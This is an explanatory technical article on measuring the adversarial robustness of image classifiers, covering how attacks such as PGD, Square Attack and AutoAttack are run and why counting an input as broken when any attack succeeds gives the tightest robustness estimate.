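# Counting an input as broken if any attack succeeds: per-example worst-case evaluation with several adversarial attacks

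## How attacks are used to measure robustness

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, where changes too small for a person to notice can turn nearly every correct answer into a wrong one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists a conventionally trained network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy drops to 0.0% when an attacker can adjust the pixels slightly. The leaderboard's top entry, a network trained to resist such changes, still labels 73.71% of the images correctly under attack.

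Evaluators get figures like these by attacking the model. For each test input, they run an algorithm that searches for a change that makes the model fail, and they count the inputs for which it finds none. Most careful evaluations run several attacks, because each attack misses some of these changes. The way evaluators combine the results into one number can change a single model's reported robustness by more than twenty percentage points.

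### Adversarial examples and threat models

Let x be an input with true label y, f the classifier, and D some measure of the distance between two inputs. Under the definition that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example for x if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

for some small number ε. The definition rests on an assumption: a change of size ε never alters what the picture really shows, so y is still the right answer for x′. Some papers also require that the model classify the original x correctly.

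The number ε is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows and can query. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense, since without one no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. An attack that fools a model with a larger change than the claim allows may reveal something useful about the model, but it does not refute the claim.

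Most work on images uses one of two distance measures. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 color image by up to 8 steps. The l2 distance is the straight-line length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Its usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5 on the same scale. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can shift each value by slightly more than 2 steps, while one who changes only a single value can shift it by half its range.

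Real attackers have no reason to respect either limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that such threat models match real threats poorly. They defend these models because they are exact, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. However, a model that withstands attacks within these limits may still fail against realistic attacks.

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be a score for every class or just the predicted label. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how a mechanism works, so most published defenses claim white-box robustness.

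Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the threat model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard for l2 and l-infinity limits even when the network has a single layer. Random testing can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of exposing it. An attack instead searches directly for a failure.

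### How an attack searches

Most white-box attacks descend from projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. The attack needs a loss L, a number that grows as the model does worse on the correct label. The gradient of L with respect to the image shows, for every color value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD starts from a random point within the permitted distance of x and repeats one update, here for the l-infinity limit:

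xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) )

Each value moves up or down by a fixed step α, according to the sign of its gradient. The projection Π then clips any change larger than ε back to ε. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, ε was 8 and α was 2, so four steps in the same direction could move a value from the original to the limit.

Attacks can also work without gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced one that needs only the scores the model returns. Its l-infinity version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each color channel pushed at random to its upper or lower limit. It then picks a square at a random position, pushes the channels inside it to one limit or the other, and queries the model. The attack keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next-highest class, and otherwise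 discards it before trying another square. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, and the search stops at the first misclassification or when the queries run out.

PGD and Square Attack fail for different reasons. PGD can fail when the gradient doesn't point in a useful direction. Square Attack uses random search, so it can miss an adversarial example by chance, especially when it is limited to few queries.

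### Why attack evidence is one-sided

A successful attack produces an x′ that proves the input is broken, and anyone can check it by measuring its distance from x and running the model on it. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because the search may have got stuck, taken too few steps, used a bad step size or maximized a badly chosen loss. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) notes that high robust accuracy can reflect either a strong defense or merely a weak attack, and that a standard evaluation cannot distinguish between them.

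The original PGD experiments show how much measured accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The same network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step gradient attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 93.2% after a single 40-step run per image to 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps each.

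They also conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This has held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 network. RobustBench lists the released version at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks. Other defenses have done far worse under stronger attacks, as the next examples show.

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value for the inputs tested. Formal verification gives a lower bound by proving, for individual inputs, that no permitted change can alter the network's answer. This bound is often far below the true value when the network wasn't designed to be verified. For one small network that was, RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 32.24% by proof and 32.64% under attack, so the true value lies between those figures.

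### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking makes gradient-based attacks fail because the model's gradients are useless to an attacker, even though adversarial inputs still exist. The k-Winners-Take-All defense, for example, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the gradient is a poor guide to the model's behavior even a step away. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a k-Winners-Take-All network that classified 79.28% of clean images correctly. One of their white-box attacks, which used the network's gradients, broke none of those images. Square Attack, a black-box attack with no access to the network's internals, reduced accuracy to 20.44%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated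 Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list a black-box attack beating a white-box one among the warning signs of masking. They found that seven of the nine defenses they examined from one leading conference relied on masked gradients, and they circumvented six of those completely and one partially.

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the particular defense being tested, within the threat model, based on a study of how that defense works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen published defenses it examined, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Those papers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

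A more recent case shows how large the error can be. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a module to an already trained network that suppresses small variations of its internal features around their mean. On RobustBench, one such network scores 72.08% under AutoAttack, against 71.07% without the module, an apparent gain of one point. An attack that replaces the module with a smoother stand-in when computing gradients lowered the score to 68.94%. *MeanSparse* had also reported adaptive tests, but on a smaller network. Since 71.07% is itself only an upper bound, these results do not prove that the module reduces robustness, but they remove the evidence that it helps.

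### The success table and its three summaries

Suppose an evaluator has run several attacks on the same test inputs under one threat model. The raw result is a success table, with one row per input and one column per attack. An entry is 1 if the attack broke the input and 0 if it failed. Inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack receive a 1 in every column, since the attacker need do nothing. An invented example with five inputs and three attacks:

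| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Broken by any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (misclassified from the start) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy left | 40% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Let T(i, j) be the table entry for input i and attack j, with n inputs and k attacks. Evaluators reduce the table to a single accuracy in three ways.

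The average over attacks takes the accuracy left by each attack and averages those figures:

1 − (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ T(i, j)

In the example this is (40 + 60 + 60)/3, or about 53%.

Best-single-attack accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any one attack achieves over the whole test set:

minⱼ [ 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ T(i, j) ]

Attack A does best here, so the result is 40%.

Pooled accuracy, also called per-example worst-case accuracy, is the share of inputs on which every attack fails:

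1 − (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ T(i, j)

Only input 5 survives all three attacks, so the worst-case robust accuracy is 20%. Attack C looks no better than B from its column alone, but it is the only attack that breaks input 4.

Pooled accuracy differs from best-single-attack accuracy only in that the worst attack is chosen separately for each input rather than once for the whole test set. Pooled accuracy can therefore never exceed best-single-attack accuracy, which can never exceed the average over attacks. All three are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and pooled accuracy is the tightest.

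Averaging accuracy over attacks, taking the strongest single attack, and pooling attacks by counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds can give very different results for the same model. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on the k-Winners-Take-All network, which left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%. Averaging gives 43.0%, the strongest single attack gives 20.44%, and pooling gives 18.50%. The paper that proposed the defense had reported 52.4%. Even the pooled figure overestimated the network's robustness. RobustBench now lists it at 7.40%, after an evaluation that ran one of the gradient attacks once and restarted Square Attack thirty times.

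## Why one successful attack is enough to count an input as broken

A claim of robustness covers every attack within the threat model. As an example of a complete claim, Athalye and colleagues give 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access who can change each value by at most 0.031, or about 8/255. This claim isn't limited to a particular attack, so any permitted change that makes the model misclassify an input refutes the claim for that input, whichever algorithm found the change. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

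Suppose a model classifies six test inputs correctly, and an evaluator runs three attacks on all of them under the same threat model:

| Attack | Inputs broken | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 50% |
| B | 3, 4 | 66.7% |
| C | 5 | 83.3% |
| Any of the three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 16.7% |

Average robust accuracy over the three attacks is 66.7%. It is 50% under the best single attack and 16.7% when an input counts as broken if any attack succeeds. An evaluator who reports 50% counts inputs 4 and 5 as robust, despite already having altered versions of both that fool the model.

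### Why pooled accuracy is the tightest of the three bounds

Let r(i, a) be 1 if the model still classifies input i correctly after attack a, and 0 if the attack breaks it. Pooled accuracy is the mean over inputs of the minimum over attacks. Best-single-attack accuracy is the minimum over attacks of the mean over inputs. For any set of attacks,

meanᵢ minₐ r(i, a) ≤ minₐ meanᵢ r(i, a)

For any attack b in the set and any input i, the lowest value over all attacks cannot exceed the value for b, so minₐ r(i, a) ≤ r(i, b). Averaging both sides over the inputs shows that pooled accuracy is at most the accuracy under b. This holds for every b, including the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy. Pooled accuracy equals that lowest accuracy only when a single attack breaks every input that any of the others breaks.

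A similar step connects pooled accuracy to the true value. Let R(i) be 1 if no permitted change fools the model on input i, and 0 if some change does. Whenever an attack succeeds, it has found such a change, so R(i) is 0. Therefore R(i) ≤ minₐ r(i, a) for every input, and averaging gives

true robust accuracy ≤ pooled accuracy ≤ best-single-attack accuracy

Adding an attack can lower pooled accuracy or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The argument holds only if every recorded success is genuine. If a faulty attack changes an input by more than the limit ε and the result is still counted as a success, pooled accuracy can fall below the true robust accuracy.

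### What per-attack rates leave open

Many papers publish only the accuracy under each attack. Because those rates don't show which inputs each attack broke, readers can only work out a range for the pooled accuracy.

Let c be the model's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy without any attack, and acc(a) its accuracy under attack a. The loss c − acc(a) is the share of all inputs that the model first got right and attack a then broke. Together, the attacks can't break a larger share than the sum of their losses, and they reach that sum only if no two of them break the same input. So

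c − Σₐ [c − acc(a)] ≤ pooled accuracy ≤ minₐ acc(a)

where zero replaces the left-hand side if it is negative. In the six-input example the losses are 50, 33.3 and 16.7 points, which add up to 100, so the rates allow anything from 0% to 50%. Both extremes are possible. Had B broken inputs 1 and 2, and C input 1, pooled accuracy would have been 50%. Had B broken 4 and 5, and C input 6, it would have been 0%. The per-attack rates would have been the same in both cases.

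The range is narrow when all but one of the attacks are weak. If a model with 80% clean accuracy keeps 50% under one attack and 78% under another, its pooled accuracy must lie between 48% and 50%. With several strong attacks, the range is too wide to be informative. For the k-Winners-Take-All network, the losses under the four attacks add up to 145 points, so the separate rates are consistent with any pooled accuracy from 0% to 20.44%. The evaluators could report a pooled accuracy of 18.50% only because they had kept the results for each input.

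The lower end of the range applies only to the pooled figure, and true robust accuracy may be lower still.

### Attack bundling

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued at length for pooling and named the method attack bundling. The report accompanied new code for CleverHans, a software library of attacks and defenses. The code runs many attacks on each input and keeps the most successful altered version. Goodfellow uses error rates instead of accuracies, so the worst case is a maximum instead of the minimum in the formulas above.

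The report criticizes the "Many Attack Table", a common kind of results table that lists the error rate under each attack but not the worst-case error rate. In Goodfellow's hypothetical example, the model errs on 1% of inputs without an attack, and on 3%, 11% and 99% under three different attacks. The 99% error rate shows that the defense has failed, but a reader may think it works well because it holds up against the other two attacks.

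A "Worst Attack Table" adds a column with the highest error rate in the row, here 99%. A rate this high is enough to show that the defense is broken, but a low rate would not show that a defense works, because the column gives only a lower bound on the true error rate, which can be far higher.

To show how far the true error rate can exceed the one in the worst-attack column, Goodfellow imagines n inputs and n attacks, where attack 1 breaks only input 1, attack 2 breaks only input 2, and so on. Each attack has an error rate of 1/n, so the worst-attack column also shows 1/n. But the true error rate is 100%, because each input has an attack that breaks it. The column shows 50% with two inputs and 1% with a hundred, and it approaches zero as n grows.

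Real attacks don't divide up the inputs this neatly, and Carlini and colleagues grant that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the pooled result. But the construction shows that no fixed correction can convert the strongest single attack's result into the pooled one, so the evaluator has to check the results for each input.

Goodfellow also states when each bound is exact. The worst-attack figure equals the true error rate if one attack is optimal on every input, meaning that it finds an adversarial example wherever one exists. The bundled figure equals the true rate if at least one attack in the bundle is optimal on each input, even if that attack differs between inputs. The second condition is easier to meet, which is why an attack that performs poorly overall can still be worth including. Attack results alone can't confirm either condition, because a failed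 attack doesn't prove that an input is safe.

The same scheme covers repeated runs of one attack. Goodfellow treats n random restarts of a gradient attack as n attacks. The evaluator can also combine other results across attacks, such as the smallest change that fools the model on each input.

An earlier paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), also took the best result for each input, but over target classes rather than algorithms. It targeted every wrong class for each image and reported the class that was easiest to reach. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it targeted 100 random classes to save time. The paper calls the easiest class the "best case" and the hardest the "worst case", because it takes the attacker's point of view. In most later work on robustness, including Goodfellow's report, "worst case" means the worst outcome for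 the model.

Choosing the strongest attack for each situation was already common in computer security, and Goodfellow doesn't claim to have invented the principle. Athalye and colleagues had briefly recommended it for adversarial examples in their discussion of adaptive attacks, where they advise evaluators to run many attacks and report "the mean over the best attack per image". Their formula is the left-hand side of the inequality above, and they propose it in place of the right-hand side.

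In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) advised comparing defenses by the single most effective attack against each. Carlini later marked that page as out of date and sent readers to the 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues, which recommends per-example results both in its checklist and in a separate section. The section calls its figure an attack success rate, but the formula takes a minimum over attacks, which gives the worst case only for accuracy. For success rates, the evaluator has to take the maximum over attacks for each input and then average over inputs.

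Carlini and colleagues call per-example reporting "strictly more useful" than reporting by attack. They are right when the goal is to judge how strong a defense is, but the pooled number alone is less useful for finding out why an attack failed, because it doesn't show which attack broke which input. Goodfellow accepts per-example reporting but still sees a use for separate error rates in the search for gradient masking. A full table of which attacks succeeded on which inputs is enough for both purposes. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking it for inputs that a gradient-free attack breaks and a gradient-based attack does not. There should be very few, and if there are many, the gradient-based attack probably needs fixing.

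### What an average over attacks describes

Each way of summarizing the table corresponds to a different attacker. Pooled accuracy measures accuracy against an attacker who tries every attack on each input and uses whichever works. Best-single-attack accuracy assumes the attacker chooses the attack with the highest overall error rate in advance and uses it on every input. The average is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one attack at random for each input and tries no other.

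DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses (Ling et al., 2019), judged defenses by averaging results across attacks. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) explains what a reported robustness of 60% would mean under this method. The attacker picks a threat model at random, choosing l-infinity limits 50% of the time, l2 limits 45%, and limits on the number of changed values 5%. The attacker then picks at random one of DEEPSEC's attacks for that threat model, and that attack fails 60% of the time. Carlini remarks that no attacker would behave this way.

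In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini gives the underlying reason. The defender commits to a defense first, and the attacker then looks for an input that gets past it. An attacker who moves second can ignore every method that doesn't work. The draft also compares averaging across threat models to forgetting the units in a calculation, because a limit of 0.03 on the largest change and a limit on the number of changed values measure different things. (Evaluators can combine them in other ways, which a later section covers.)

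The average is also easy to inflate. If the evaluator in the six-input example adds three attacks that break nothing, the average accuracy rises from 66.7% to 83.3%. The model hasn't changed, and an attacker can still break five of the six inputs, so pooled accuracy stays at 16.7%.

Carlini's main example of a wrong conclusion is about adversarial training, which trains a network to classify adversarial examples correctly. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC highlighted a version called NAT because it had the highest average security against all attacks. Carlini objects that actual attacks leave NAT less accurate than the PGD-based training of Mądry and colleagues under every distance measure.

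Averaging may not be the only cause of this error. DEEPSEC built its attacks against an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones, so it never attacked the defenses directly. Its version of the PGD-based training also used too small a network, trained it for 20 passes over the data instead of 83, and mixed in unaltered images. Carlini suggests these differences may explain why DEEPSEC ranked NAT, a weaker form of adversarial training, above the PGD-based version. Pooling the same flawed results might also have favored NAT. The NAT example is therefore weak evidence against averaging in particular. A better argument is that the average doesn't describe any real attacker.

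### When two defenses each win against one attack

Papers that compare defenses often find that one does better against attack X and the other against attack Y. Carlini and colleagues consider such findings useless, especially when one of the attacks is much weaker than the other. Their remedy is to compare the defenses on pooled results. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two defended models, D and E, each classify the same 100 inputs correctly before any attack:

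| | Defense D | Defense E |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack X | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy under attack Y | 40% | 55% |
| Average over attacks | 50% | 52.5% |
| Best-single-attack accuracy | 40% | 50% |
| Pooled accuracy | 40% | 5% |

On D, attack Y breaks every input that X breaks, plus 20 more. On E, the attacks break 50 and 45 of the 100 inputs, with no overlap. E looks more robust than D by both the average and the best single attack, but an attacker who uses both methods can defeat it on 95 inputs.

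Pooling the attacks gives each defense a single figure, so the comparison doesn't depend on which attack the reader looks at. Carlini and colleagues add that two defenses being compared must face the same threat model. They consider it meaningless to compare a model built to withstand small changes to every value with one built to withstand large changes to a few values.

The ranking is also provisional, because a third attack might break all 40 inputs that survive on D and leave D below E.

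### Whether an attacker can try everything

Pooling assumes that someone can try many attacks on an input and keep whichever one works. This assumption is harmless when measuring robust accuracy, because an input counts as broken however long the search takes. Carlini and colleagues note that some researchers measure robustness to learn how a system might behave under the worst natural conditions, or how far machine learning still is from human abilities. Neither purpose requires a real attacker. They advise evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary in every case.

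The assumption that an attacker can bundle attacks matters more when someone uses the pooled figure to predict how often real attacks will succeed. Goodfellow discusses several situations in which an attacker may be unable to do this, and has better answers to some than to others.

A white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters, can run every attack on a private copy, discard the failures and send only the successful input to the real system. Goodfellow uses this to answer the common objection that a service could ban accounts that appear to be testing attacks. The service receives one input, and the account has no failed attempts on record. This answer is convincing for white-box attackers, but not for attackers who have to experiment on the service itself. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can count suspicious attempts and close the account before the attacker has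 tried every attack. How much protection this gives depends on how easily the attacker can open another account, which a table of attack successes doesn't measure.

Goodfellow argues that an attacker who can send inputs and see the outputs can also try the whole bundle of attacks and use the best result. This is true if queries are unlimited. Carlini and colleagues report that black-box attacks needing more than 100,000 queries are not unusual, so a query limit can rule out much of a bundle. If the threat model sets a limit, it applies to all the attacks combined. Three attacks that use 5,000 queries each amount to one attacker with 15,000 queries per input. An evaluator who reports their pooled result as robustness against 5,000 queries understates the model's robustness under that threat model. Goodfellow's report does not discuss how to divide a limited number of queries among the attacks.

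An attacker with neither a copy of the model nor query access can't see which attack worked. Goodfellow proposes testing the altered versions on a collection of other models and sending the one that fools the most of them, in the hope that it also fools the target. This strategy is reasonable but will sometimes pick the wrong version. In the six-input example, an attacker who always picks correctly breaks five inputs, while one who knows only the overall rates and always uses attack A breaks three. Pooled accuracy is calculated as if the attacker always picks correctly, so it can overstate what this attacker achieves. Goodfellow concedes that researchers had no clear method for evaluating black-box robustness and repeats the advice of Athalye and colleagues to evaluate mainly in the white-box setting. That advice is sensible for measuring the model, but white-box evaluation doesn't show how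 well an attacker without access would do. A later section covers a related difficulty with models that behave randomly, where a version that worked in testing may fail when the attacker sends it again.

Goodfellow also concedes that even an attacker with a perfect copy may not know the starting input in advance and may have too little time to run many attacks on it. The report offers no answer to this case, but Athalye and colleagues supply part of one. They reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power and argue that a defense is no more robust because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. The attacks in a bundle also don't depend on each other, so an attacker with enough machines can run them in parallel and wait only for the slowest. Neither point helps when the deadline is so short that a single attack barely finishes. Such a deadline is a real limit on the attacker,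 so the threat model should include it and the evaluator should pool only attacks that can meet it.

Even under these limits, a deployed system may face more than one attacker. If three people each have one attempt at getting the same image past a filter, and each uses a different attack, the filter fails if any of them succeeds. The pooled result still describes what happens to the filter, even though no one person tried all three attacks.

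## How an attack ensemble is built and run

A pooled result depends on which attacks the evaluator runs, because an input that none of them breaks counts as robust. For image classifiers, evaluators usually use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. They had found that even papers that tried to follow published evaluation advice could overestimate robustness, and they blamed the need to retune attacks for every new defense. AutoAttack therefore uses the same settings for every model.

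### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack begins with Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of its 100 iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The long steps explore the permitted region before shorter ones refine the best candidate. AutoAttack runs this search once on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct class.

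It then runs APGD again with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), and aims at one particular wrong class at a time. Let z be the model's raw scores, y the correct class, t the target, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on the scores from highest to lowest. The attack tries to raise

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The numerator is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the target's. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can push p so close to 1 that the computed cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. The DLR loss avoids this problem because its denominator is also a difference between scores, so the constant cancels out. The attack runs for 100 iterations on each of nine targets, the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all of the wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but only nine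 of the 999 in ImageNet.

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) searches for the smallest change that makes the model fail, whereas APGD searches for the most damaging change of a permitted size. At each iteration, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves the input toward it. AutoAttack again uses nine targets and 100 iterations for each. Without targets, FAB would need the gradient of every class score at every iteration, which takes too much computation for datasets with many classes.

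Square Attack, the random search described earlier, comes last. It makes a single run of up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein wanted the attacks to differ for two reasons. First, some classifiers defeat one or more of the attacks almost completely, but in their tests at least one of the four always worked well. Second, on other classifiers, several attacks leave about the same accuracy but break different inputs, so pooling them lowers the accuracy further. They also expected FAB to work on some models with masked gradients, but it broke no inputs on the k-Winners-Take-All network. Square Attack is the main safeguard against masking because the other three attacks all use gradients.

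### Dropping the inputs that are already broken

An input that survives everything goes through 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries. Most inputs don't need that much work. Once one attack has broken an input, no later attack can change its status, so the evaluator can drop it and pass only the survivors on. Goodfellow gives the same rule for any attacker who wants the highest error rate: stop spending computation on an input as soon as the model misclassifies it. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

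```
survivors = test inputs the model classifies correctly
kept = empty

for attack in [APGD on cross-entropy, targeted APGD on DLR,
               targeted FAB, Square Attack]:
    broken = empty
    for each input x with label y in survivors:
        x_adv = attack(model, x, y)
        if distance(x, x_adv) <= eps and model(x_adv) != y:
            kept[x] = x_adv
            add x to broken
    credit[attack] = size of broken
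    survivors = survivors without broken

pooled accuracy = size of survivors / number of test inputs
```

The distance check matters most for FAB, because the smallest change it finds may still be larger than ε. A targeted attack can skip its remaining targets once it succeeds on one.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 8,714 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the single cross-entropy run leaves 4,475 of them unbroken. The two nine-target attacks, which account for 1,800 of the 1,900 iterations, therefore process about half as many images as they otherwise would. The saving is smaller for more robust models, because more of their inputs go through every attack.

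### What the order of attacks changes

Let C be the set of inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack, and Bⱼ the inputs in C that attack j breaks when it runs on all of them. After the last attack, the survivors are

C \ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₖ)

The order of the attacks does not affect the pooled accuracy, because an input counts as broken if any attack breaks it. The order does affect how much credit each attack receives, because an attack is credited only with the inputs it breaks that no earlier attack broke. It also affects the running time, because each attack takes its time per input multiplied by the number of inputs still unbroken.

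Suppose a model classifies 1,000 inputs correctly. Attack A takes 1 second per input and breaks 500. Attack B takes 10 seconds per input and breaks 450, including 440 that A also breaks.

| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 1,000 × 1 + 500 × 10 = 6,000 s | 1,000 × 10 + 550 × 1 = 10,550 s |
| Credit to A | 500 | 60 |
| Credit to B | 10 | 450 |
| Survivors | 490 | 490 |

The log of the A-first run alone could make B look nearly useless, although B breaks 45% of the inputs by itself. The number of inputs credited to an attack in a cascade is therefore a poor measure of its strength. The cascade also leaves gaps in the success table, because it never tries later attacks on inputs that an earlier one broke. To look for gradient masking or publish accuracy under each attack, an evaluator has to run every attack on every input. Croce and Hein report separate accuracies for all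 four of their attacks, which a cascade alone could not have produced.

The argument assumes that the model is deterministic and that each attack's outcome on an input doesn't depend on what ran before. Random starting points can violate the second assumption. If an attack draws its random numbers for a whole batch from one stream, removing some inputs changes the draws for the others, even with a fixed seed. Running the attacks in a different order may then break slightly different inputs. Giving each input its own seed for each attack solves this. A shared limit on time or queries also makes the order matter, because early attacks can leave too little for later ones.

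### Which altered input to keep

When the goal is only to count broken inputs, any successful change will do, and the cascade keeps the first one it finds. Goodfellow describes two other goals for which the choice of change matters.

An evaluator can record the smallest change that fools the model on each input, taken over all attacks. Sorting the inputs by the size of this change gives a curve of error rate against the limit ε, so one set of results covers many threat models. If the smallest changes found for three inputs are 2/255, 5/255 and 9/255, two of the three count as broken at a limit of 8/255 and one at a limit of 4/255. FAB suits this purpose well. An attack such as PGD doesn't minimize the size of its changes, so it often uses the full amount that the limit allows.

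The other goal is to find the altered input on which the model is most confident in a wrong class. It applies to defenses that refuse to answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold. For a single input, the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold, as long as it is at least one half. Knowing it helps with a batch, because the attacker can stop working on inputs that have already passed it and spend the time on the rest.

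Goodfellow demonstrated an attack ensemble on a network for handwritten digits, with ε set to 0.3. The ensemble combined a 40-step PGD attack, a 1,000-step PGD attack and random noise. It was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone, but adding several restarts of each attack made the ensemble stronger.

When the goal is to find the smallest change or the most confident error, every attack has to run on every input, even after one succeeds, because a later attack may find a better result. The exception is when a known threshold makes further attacks unnecessary. The order of the attacks still doesn't affect the final result, because a minimum or maximum doesn't depend on the order of the values.

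### Graded outcomes in image segmentation

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class such as "road" or "bird" to every pixel. An attack usually makes the model misclassify some pixels, rather than all or none, so the evaluator needs a measure of damage to decide which attack was most harmful.

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. The other common measure is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, IoU is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class, receive its label, or both. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over classes.

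Pixel accuracy and mean IoU (mIoU) can differ on which attack is worst. Suppose an image has 90 background pixels and 10 pixels showing a bird. Attack A makes the model label 20 of the background pixels as bird. Pixel accuracy falls to 80%, and the IoU is 70/90 for the background and 10/30 for the bird, a mean of 56%. Attack B makes the model label the whole bird as background. Pixel accuracy is still 90%, but the IoU is 90/100 for the background and zero for the bird, a mean of 45%. An evaluator who keeps the worst result for each image would therefore keep A's by pixel accuracy but B's by mIoU.

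In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity ran ten attacks on every image and kept the one with the lowest pixel accuracy or the lowest mIoU, depending on which measure they were reporting. This gives the exact worst case over the ten attacks when the final score averages per-image scores. But researchers usually compute mIoU over the whole test set, adding up the pixel counts from all images before dividing. The effect of switching attacks on one image then depends on which attacks the evaluator chose for the others.

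*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) uses a greedy search to combine the results of several attacks. Its Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) makes three runs of 300 iterations, each with a different loss. The search first assigns every image the attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the test set. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. After 5 to 10 rounds, usually no single switch lowers it further. The search needs only the stored pixel counts, so it adds almost nothing to the running time.

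The greedy search may miss the worst combination, and a different random order may give a different result. However, an attacker with these three attacks could always achieve the mIoU it returns, so that value is still a valid upper bound on the model's mIoU under attack.

For one of their own robust models at a limit of 8/255, Croce and colleagues report these results:

| Attack loss | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
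|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.7% | 75.9% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 73.9% | 41.3% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 77.4% | 38.4% |
| All three pooled | 71.7% | 34.6% |

The balanced loss gives more weight to rare classes. Of the three attacks, the one that uses this loss lowers pixel accuracy the least and mIoU the most. SEA includes no gradient-free attack, so it may overestimate the robustness of models with masked gradients, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge.

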